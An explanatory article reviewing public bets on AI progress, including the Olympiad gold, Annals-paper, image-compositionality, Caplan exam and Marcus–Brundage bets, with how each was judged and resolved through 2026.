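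This is a good argument about what changed between May and July 2025, but it does much less to undermine the bet, which compared forecasts from 2021 and 2022. If AI systems could already do most of what a gold medal required by May 2025, then progress over the previous three years had been faster than Christiano expected. Before the contest, he had already put public progress in AI mathematics near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

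The uneven difficulty of the 2025 exam supports Christiano's view that luck would matter. He had worried about an easy year, and this exam was unusually favorable to contestants who could skip the sixth problem. But he expected the most likely winner to be a traditional theorem prover in a year with a gold cutoff of 28 points or lower. The winners were general-purpose language models, and they needed 35. Christiano also attributed part of his error to how the bet was chosen. Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they disagreed most, so Christiano was more likely to be wrong about it than about a random question.

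A separate $500 bet had simpler terms. A user of the forum LessWrong bet Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's research institute, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2026. The AI had to take the latest exam, its developers could keep it private, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. The July results met those terms, so the user won. The user had argued that people would have no fundamental advantage left once AI beat them at mathematics. Commenters objected that Olympiad problems are designed to have short solutions that a student can find in hours, while research problems may take years and may involve conjectures that turn out to be false.

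### Litt's bet on the *Annals*

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, was mocking exaggerated claims about AI on social media when Tamay Besiroglu proposed a bet about mathematical research. Litt accepted. Besiroglu bet on faster AI progress, although in 2022 he and Matthew Barnett had bet against a list of milestones that included Olympiad gold.

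*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms of a bet between Besiroglu and Litt. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, the best AI models can write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. The models must do this without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write one. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so he needed at least a 75 percent chance of winning to break even on average. He thought AI was likely to contribute to an *Annals* paper by March 2030, but "quite unlikely" to produce one alone.

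Litt was also the judge, an obvious conflict of interest that he reduced by promising to favor Besiroglu in unclear cases. He said the ability had to be repeatable, because the bet was meant to test whether AI was better than top mathematicians at research. One lucky paper would not be enough, although he would accept something as big as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He left open what would happen if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others.

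Less than a year later, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose and had underrated even the models that already existed (February 2026 essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*). He still wondered whether a model could invent an important new concept or ask the right question. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would have recommended the paper on the result to the *Annals* without hesitation if a person had written it. But the paper was in discrete geometry, and the bet required number theory.

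On August 1 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems. It said that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade, and that each solution cost under $2,000. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Litt conceded the bet within days, but told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that AI had still not met the standard and would "very soon."

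Litt's concession was therefore a forecast, made about three and a half years before the deadline. He said he had been wrong about both the speed of progress and what research requires. He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covered a small part of what mathematicians do. The models still lacked many human skills, but they made up for it by being far better than any person at others.

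### Has AI met Litt's standard since?

The people who bet on AI probably won, and it took only about two months. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The most important paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are below a number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than √*x*. OpenAI's model proved a weaker limit of roughly *x*^(7/8), known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

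The paper's quality is hardly in doubt. Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques the proof used, told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the result (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). Another mathematician said in The Straits Times, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal" (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026).

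The budget is harder to check. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that a typical result in the release used $100 to $1,000 of computing. But OpenAI said the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from its standard procedure, so that proof may have cost far more. Outsiders also can't easily confirm that the models had no mathematical help, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

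The rest of the release is better evidence that the ability is repeatable and cheap. The model tried about 4,000 problems. If each attempt cost between $100 and $1,000, the whole run, including failures, cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The average cost per paper would meet Litt's limit if the run produced at least 4 papers of *Annals* quality at the low estimate, or 40 at the high one. Leech and colleagues count at least three results in the release as worthy of a Fields Medal, and report that 90 of the solved problems were on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. Not all of these results are in number theory, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. Still, because unclear cases went to Besiroglu, Litt would have had trouble ruling in his own favor after October.

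On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean community verified it. Litt had given this proof as his example of a single result that would be enough, but he had specified that the AI must find it autonomously. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof seems to have required Alpöge's expertise. Alpöge says he combined two ideas and guided Claude to the right setting, after which Claude far outpaced him. The proof is therefore weaker evidence for Besiroglu's side of the bet than OpenAI's results, although it is the most famous result of the year.

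Litt had been too slow in 2025, but he adjusted faster than most forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and around 2035 just before the announcement, though some forecasters had probably not updated old entries. Afterward, the price of a real-money contract on whether someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50. Mowshowitz considered the rise in the contract, which concerns a central problem in computer science, an overreaction.

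In a comment on the blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), a reader said he had won a one-penny bet with another reader that someone would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027. He let the loser keep the penny.

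## How fast were bets against language and image models lost?

People who bet against language models expected to lose within a year, while a bet against image models ran its full three years. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by 2026. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would reliably get As on his exams by 2029, and by that spring he thought he would probably lose. The image bet, between the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor, ran from June 2022 to June 2025.

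### A raven with a key in its mouth

In 2022 OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, could draw most objects but often combined them wrongly. If a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. The ability to combine parts correctly is called compositionality. Alexander expected a few months of ordinary research to fix such mistakes. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that the system had no internal model of the world, and called the problem "AI-complete," meaning that solving it would take something like human-level AI.

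In *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explained why he was confident. Gary Marcus had published simple questions that the language model GPT-2 got wrong, as evidence that the field needed a different approach. Alexander gave nine of them to an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples. He accepted that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, because a programmer could fix a crude chatbot's mistakes one by one without making it intelligent. But he guessed that a bigger image model would solve DALL-E 2's problems too.

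On June 1, 2025, the two would test the best image model available, which Alexander would choose, on five scenes:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space with a lipstick-wearing fox in their arms
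- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art

The model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the scenes, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If he and Vitor disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Allowing ten tries per prompt made the test much easier. A model that drew each scene correctly one time in ten would have a 1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent chance of passing any one prompt, and a 77 percent chance of passing at least three of the five. The bet therefore tested whether a model could draw such scenes at all, but was a poor test of whether it could do so reliably.

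### Five rounds of pictures

Alexander announced in September 2022 that he had already won. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his staff check the claim. Chen judged another round in January 2024.

| Date | Model | Judge | Scenes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | The same Imagen pictures | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
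| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5 of 5 |

In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander credited Imagen with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He gave the robot farmer the benefit of the doubt because it wore a little hat. He also noted that Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so if he was right, a winning model had existed before he and Vitor made the bet.

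Surge AI asked ten of its raters whether each picture matched its prompt. Nine said the best cat picture did. They split evenly on the llama, because some thought the object on its rear was a globe, and nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer. Other raters saw some of the pictures without the prompts and tried to guess what the prompts were. None of the published guesses for the basketball picture mentioned a farmer or a cathedral, which suggests that Alexander saw these partly because he was looking for them. When 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2, they preferred DALL-E 2 on two of the five prompts. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

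Forecasters made a similar mistake. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people together gave a 90 percent chance that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023. But DALL-E 3 still couldn't put the key in the raven's mouth or the bell on the llama's tail. It put lipstick on the fox in one picture, but the astronaut wasn't quite holding the fox.

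Imagen 3 probably reached the required standard by December 2024, but Alexander couldn't reach Chen to confirm this, so he let the bet continue. GPT-4o then drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander concluded that the strict judges had been right about the earlier models, which had drawn some scenes correctly by coincidence.

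If Imagen 3 did pass, it took about two and a half years. Alexander won because he had allowed three years in the bet, but his original guess of a few months was much too optimistic.

Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander agreed that this was bad behavior and apologized.

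### Did five pictures show mastery?

Alexander said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality." Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but denied that the result showed mastery. Marcus had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because he thought it was stupid. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and developers can fix any known failure by training on similar examples.

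Marcus then asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. Marcus found half a dozen failures like these in less than an hour, and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

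Alexander replied that his own post had included a failure of this kind. He had asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, and GPT-4o couldn't get everything right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected models to do better when they could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. As for the training data, he said GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty.

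The evidence supports Alexander on the training data, because GPT-4o also correctly drew a new scene that Marcus tried, in which a scientist at a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But Marcus is right that five prompts can't establish a general skill. By mid-2025 GPT-4o could arrange a few familiar objects correctly, but it still struggled with crowded scenes and unusual bodies. The result counts most against Vitor's claim that the problem needed something like human-level AI, because GPT-4o drew all five of the bet's scenes even though it miscounted a bear's heads.

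### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu made two bets, one with Tomás B. for 2026 and one with Nathan Helm-Burger for 2030. They would lose each bet if AI reached any two of their seven milestones. Barnett later reviewed the milestones and found he had set most of them too low.

| Milestone | Requirement | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | Over 80% in every subject | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
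| Size of a training run | 10^30 operations, or $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | Computing power was doubling every six months, which would be fast enough |
| MATH, high school competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| APPS, programming problems | Over 80% of the hardest problems, with one program each that passes every test | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
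| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal | Probably easier than he had assumed |
| Household robot | Washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | Still a good prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime |

Barnett began to change his mind a few months after making the offer, when a new model did much better on MATH. He had relied on other people's descriptions of the test as very hard. When he downloaded the problems, he found that many were simple enough for ordinary calculation software. The previous best score, 6.9 percent, had come from a version of GPT-2, so it was low more because the model was weak than because the problems were hard. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50 percent for the 2026 bet, which was at even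 odds, and 25 percent for the 2030 bet, which was at 3:1. He therefore expected only to break even on each.

By November 2022 Barnett thought he would probably lose. He explained in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that he had underestimated how fast AI would develop, and hadn't noticed that existing trends already implied a loss unless progress slowed down a lot. A few hours studying the tests and the trends would have revealed the second mistake.

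Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. He did not think he had lost yet, because he doubted that GPT-4, which averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, had passed 80 percent in all 57 subjects. But he expected to lose, and thought that even a win would probably come down to a technicality. Besiroglu held out until December 23. Barnett had conceded about three years before the 2026 deadline and Besiroglu about two, and both paid. One of the winners reserved the right to return the money if progress turned out to be slow.

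Later events bore out the concessions. AI systems reached Olympiad gold in July 2025, and by one commenter's count they also passed the other mathematics and benchmark milestones, which a model can attempt on a computer. The physical tasks, involving the robot and the self-driving car, were still unfinished.

One commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the view he had bet against, that AI could become extremely dangerous within three to seven years of 2022. Barnett disagreed, because his forecast depended on what people meant by AGI. Over two years, his median estimate for AI that did very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His estimate for AI that radically transformed human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and it was still much later because regulation, war or other setbacks could cause long delays. The lost bet was good evidence about the first forecast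 but much weaker evidence about the second. Still, Barnett brought the second forward by more than 20 years, so he evidently gave the benchmarks some weight there too.

### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had told him that AI could already beat most of their students, and Caplan took the result as evidence that enthusiasts were cherry-picking. Barnett thought a D was remarkable, because ten years earlier a computer could barely understand the questions, and he proposed a bet.

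*AI Bet!* sets out the terms of Caplan's bet with Barnett. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and grade its answers as he would a student's. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins $500 if it gets at least an A− on five of the six; otherwise, Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his $500 at the start. The terms don't say whether Caplan must return that payment if he loses. If he doesn't, Barnett can at best break even.

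Caplan is both a bettor and the grader, so Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who can replace an unfair exam with an earlier one. Tabarrok is a sensible choice because he is Caplan's colleague but was already more impressed by AI than Caplan was.

Caplan based his side of the bet on history, estimating that at least 95 percent of new technologies are oversold and then disappoint. A commenter pointed out that anyone who reasons this way will usually be right but will miss every technology that transforms the world until it is too obvious to ignore.

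GPT-4 came out about two months later. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave it the same exam and awarded it 66 points, where 60 was enough for an A. A reader then ran the exam again for Caplan, who reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he gave it 73 points, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

The two runs also showed that GPT-4 was inconsistent. One question asked whether evidence that students have trouble borrowing should make a selfish person more eager to stay in school. Caplan's answer was yes, because education should pay better than other investments if loans are scarce. GPT-4 agreed in Barnett's run and got full marks, but disagreed in Caplan's and got four out of ten. The bet allows only one attempt at each exam, so this inconsistency could affect the result.

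Caplan had published his suggested answers in January, and at first he suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on them. Friends assured him that it hadn't. To make sure, he gave GPT-4 the midterm from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. The second exam is much better evidence than the first, because GPT-4 could not have seen the answers.

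Caplan wrote that relying on base rates had misled him. He wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. An AI with a 50 percent chance of an A on each exam would get at least five As out of six about 11 percent of the time, so on that forecast Barnett was very likely to lose. Within about three months, after GPT-4's first A, Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10 to 15 percent, close to Barnett's chance under the earlier forecast. Caplan's new estimate is roughly what one would expect if the AI had a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam.

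Caplan did not concede, because he could still win by luck and inflation was reducing the value of what he might owe. His grading could also keep the AI from getting an A. When GPT-4 wrote that a universal basic income experiment might show whether the policy worked, he took off points partly because it had missed what he considered the real purpose, to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. A commenter objected that he was penalizing GPT-4 for disagreeing with his politics. But GPT-4 still got the top mark, so this kind of grading would probably have to get much harsher to win him the bet. In early 2025 traders on Manifold gave him a 7 percent chance of winning.

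Some of Caplan's readers doubted that exam results were much evidence of how useful AI would be at work. Caplan and Barnett have a separate bet on economic growth, which is closer to that question. According to Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if inflation-adjusted world output rises more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year by 2043.

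## What must AI do by the end of 2027 to win the Marcus–Brundage bet?

Miles Brundage wins his bet with Gary Marcus if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so AI must do at least one of them even if it can do the other seven. Marcus is still the favorite, though AI's mathematical results in 2026 have greatly improved Brundage's chances.

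### The terms

Marcus and Brundage published the bet on December 30, 2024. Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses if AI falls short, and Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if it succeeds. They took the tasks from lists Marcus had proposed as tests of AGI, but left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics.

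| Level | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions |
| Ordinary adult | Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text |
| Ordinary adult | Write biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, without obvious invented facts |
| Ordinary adult | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
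| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases |
| Expert | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language |
| Exceptional | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction |
| Exceptional | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays |
| Exceptional | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries |
| Exceptional | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check |

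A panel of judges chosen by mutual agreement will decide the bet, which may take months. The judges will consider whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. AI can therefore pass a task that nobody has tried. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

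Testing all ten tasks at the full allowance would cost $10 million in computing and take 100 person-weeks, while the bet has $22,000 at stake. The terms don't say who would pay. The judges will probably have to look at what companies and researchers have demonstrated, then estimate how much better AI would do with the full allowance.

Brundage's break-even probability of 10/11, or about 91 percent, is a poor measure of what he believes, because both men will donate their full sums whoever wins. If Brundage thought Marcus would choose a charity as good as his own, he would risk only some reputation and could accept the bet at any probability. The odds are an even poorer measure of what Marcus believes, as the two men warned.

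Brundage's other forecasts are better evidence that he meant it. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, quotes him expecting "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027." He also expected AI to become capable in 2025 of causing a very serious incident, with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. The review rated that forecast probably false.

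### Films, novels, obituaries and games

AI is closest to passing the task of answering questions about novels. At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* concluded that AI could perhaps already do this, and named no other task on the list that it could do. The judges will need novels published after the model was trained, because it may have seen reviews of older ones. They will also have to decide how many wrong answers a "reliable" reader may give.

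A film is harder because the model has to combine pictures, sound and timing. The judges could test whether it knows when to laugh by comparing the moments it picks with an audience's laughter. Answers about ambiguous films are harder to assess. In the comments on Marcus and Brundage's announcement, one reader thought it debatable whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife, while another said an AI that missed the clues certainly wouldn't be AGI. Marcus, who isn't a judge, replied that he would accept "hard to say" with considerations on each side.

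For the obituaries, the judges have to decide whether the writing is engaging and whether any invented facts are "obvious." AI can use reliable sources, and the allowance would easily cover a second system that could check every sentence against them. But in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) gave not making things up as his first example of something people can do and machines still struggle with. The standard of writing is also high. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the AI's work was still mostly just "minimally sufficient," which would not get an obituary into the *New York Times*.

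AI has made clear progress on video games. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps and several months of play. A month later, a newer Claude model, Fable, finished the similar *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which according to the post is not far from the time a typical ten-year-old would need.

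The bet requires learning almost any *new* game, though, and the internet is full of guides to Pokémon. The card game *Slay the Spire* is a less encouraging example. Using software built for the game, AI agents won six of ten runs at the easiest level but none of 21 at a slightly harder one. Planned Obsolescence compared the agents with a top player who had practiced for 50 hours, whereas the bet requires only learning the basics and solving some original puzzles. The judges could settle this task fairly easily by giving a general-purpose model several unreleased games and an afternoon with each.

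### Legal briefs and bug-free code

Inventing cases should be the easier problem to fix in a legal brief, because a system can check that every cited case exists before it finishes. One reader of the announcement thought AI was most likely to succeed at briefs and obituaries if developers added this kind of check. A brief can still misstate what a real case decided, and the bet's judges would have to decide whether that counts as inventing one. They also need to find the brief "cogent" and "persuasive," and the natural test would be to have lawyers compare it with human briefs without knowing which is which.

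The coding task is stricter, because professional programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug. Its difficulty also depends heavily on the program. One commenter pointed out that a compiler is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and that 10,000 lines can express far more in one language than in another. The judges will have to choose the programs and decide how long to search for bugs before accepting that there are none.

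Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checked code, is unusual evidence for the bet's programming task. But the task requires a program that does what a user wants, and no proof checker can confirm that from a loose description. An expert mathematician also guided Claude, while the bet allows for a user who can't program.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, AI should be able to write a very good medium-sized program before the deadline, though the program might still not be "bug-free".

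### Converting proofs

Of the four exceptional tasks, AI is most likely to pass the one on mathematical proofs. Mathematicians write most proofs in prose, and formalizing one means rewriting it in a language such as Lean.

The original task covered "arbitrary" proofs. A proof may rely on a chain of earlier papers, so formalizing one paper could mean formalizing much of a field. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who later conceded the *Annals* bet, raised concerns about the task and discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed it. Marcus and Brundage then softened it. The judges must use only proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that connect to those libraries through at most *N* extra pages of reading. Marcus and Brundage left *N* to be announced. A system passes if it succeeds on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

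A perfect score is still hard to get. A system that formalizes 95 percent of such papers would get all 20 right only 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). It would need a success rate of about 96.6 percent to have an even chance.

Events in 2026 suggest that AI could complete this task by the end of 2027. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that the Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. A model that can write that much valid Lean probably has most of the skill the task requires.

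The AI would also have to follow somebody else's argument, which may be incomplete. De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that human proofs often contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. A strong system might fill the gaps or find its own proof of the same theorem. The judges would have to decide whether a new proof counts as a conversion. They would also need experts to check that each formal theorem means the same as the original, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean.

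### Does mathematics count as a scientific discovery?

Brundage's best chance of a prize-level success is probably in mathematics. In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these two problems. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of other results, some of which mathematicians compared to work that wins the Fields Medal.

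AI must make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges could decide that a theorem is not a scientific discovery. Navier–Stokes may be the best candidate because physicists and engineers use the equations. But judging by earlier coverage that Williams links to, OpenAI apparently spent millions of dollars on it, which would exceed the bet's rough allowance. De Toffoli and Duede also describe a heated dispute over how to divide credit between AI and human mathematicians.

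The Riemann proof also involved too much human help. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but attributed much of it to Alpöge, who worked with Claude for months. His work went well over the allowance of ten person-weeks and was more than "little or no" involvement. OpenAI's October results are better evidence for Brundage, because the company applied a mostly standard procedure to thousands of problems.

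The word "paradigm-shifting" may be the bigger obstacle. Marcus wrote that no new techniques or concepts had yet come out of the Riemann proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop." De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a real proof has to give people insight. That definition of proof is too strict, since the checkers have established that the hypothesis is true, but insight is a reasonable standard for a discovery that changes a field. Mathematicians may yet extract new ideas from the code.

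Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Marcus takes nearly the opposite view, comparing the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an astonishing feat that didn't generalize to much else. He thinks AI succeeded because a computer can check a proof, a kind of check rarely possible in biology or medicine. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything that can be tested, including AI research.

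A discovery in biology or chemistry would usually also need laboratory experiments, and an allowance of computing and ten weeks of labor wouldn't be enough for many. One reader of the original announcement suggested that a specialized system could succeed, as AlphaFold had in predicting protein structures. AlphaFold's developers won a Nobel Prize, but they had chosen the problem and built the system for it, most of which AI would have to do itself to meet the terms of the bet.

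### Prize-level books and screenplays

The writing tasks look hardest. In August 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence said AI agents wrote so poorly that they might not be able to write up their own mathematical discoveries for a top journal by the end of 2026. It also said AI could probably already produce a simple visual novel as good as the trashiest ones people buy on Steam, an online game store, but clearly couldn't match the best.

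The book task requires both fiction and nonfiction. Prize-winning nonfiction often depends on interviews and archives, which are difficult for an AI working almost alone. Screenplays are shorter and need less research, so Brundage may have a better chance with them. The Academy's rules reserve the writing Oscars for human authors, so the bet's judges will have to assess the quality of an AI's screenplay themselves.

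One reader suggested giving judges unfamiliar books or scripts, some by AI and some by award-winning humans. The AI would pass if the judges grouped its work with the winners' work. This would stop judges from marking a book down because a machine wrote it, but they could mistake competent imitation for greatness, especially if they had only a few examples.

Another reader complained that the terms allow cherry-picking. With $1 million of computing, a model could write a great many novels, and a gifted editor who read them all and chose the best would be doing an important part of the work. The judges would have to limit that kind of selection or require the AI to choose the best novel itself.

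### Why eight out of ten is so demanding

Marcus wins if AI fails at least three of the ten tasks. Seven of the tasks don't require prize-level work. If AI passes all seven, it needs only one of the other three, and a mathematical discovery might be enough. If it fails one of the seven, it needs two of the other three, so it must write a prize-level book or screenplay.

Suppose AI has a 50 percent chance of passing each of the three prize-level tasks and a 90 percent chance on each of the other seven, and that the results are independent. Brundage then has a 62 percent chance of winning, well below his break-even point of 91 percent. If the chance on each prize-level task is 30 percent, his chance of winning falls to 40 percent. In practice the results would not be independent, because the tasks would share models and judges, but the example shows how optimistic someone must be to consider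 these odds favorable.

Scott Alexander agreed with Tamay Besiroglu that Brundage had given Marcus overly favorable terms. In a post copied on the wiki page *Miles Brundage*, he wrote that Marcus's public statements sounded to him as if modern AI were mostly hype, yet the bet was about Nobel-caliber discoveries. This is a fair criticism of the bet as a test of Marcus's views, since almost no human could pass the three prize-level tasks. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but Marcus would still win if AI achieved seven, which would also be extraordinary.

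Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* judged the forecast correct. On September 2, 2026, responding to Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, Marcus wrote that the number solved still looked to be "approximately zero."

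That count is defensible if "solved" means that AI has done a task reliably, without invented facts or bugs. It is probably too low by the bet's standard, which includes anything AI could do with some extra work and $1 million of computing. At least the task about novels seems within reach by that standard. Marcus also wrote before OpenAI's October results and the Riemann proof, which strongly support counting the task on converting proofs.

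The 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning and Brundage 17 percent. At those odds, a fair stake for Brundage against Marcus's $2,000 would have been about $410 instead of $20,000.

Forecasters have often underestimated AI recently, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and forecasters with excellent records had underestimated it even more. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Brundage's views resemble theirs, and a delay like that could easily make him lose a bet with a fixed deadline.

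The 17 percent figure is probably too low, and about one in three seems more reasonable. AI may well complete most of the tasks on the list by the end of 2027, but to win, Brundage also needs either judges who will accept a mathematical result as a scientific discovery or a model that writes far better than those of 2026.

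## Why do so many challenges to bet on AGI go unaccepted?

Most unaccepted challenges are addressed to one well-known person, on terms the challenger wrote alone. That person may have good reasons to decline, even if they believe their own predictions. Gary Marcus has challenged Elon Musk repeatedly and says Musk never answered. The writer Freddie deBoer challenged Scott Alexander, who replied with different terms.

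### Marcus's challenges to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. In his open letter *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he mentioned that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had suggested using Long Bets.

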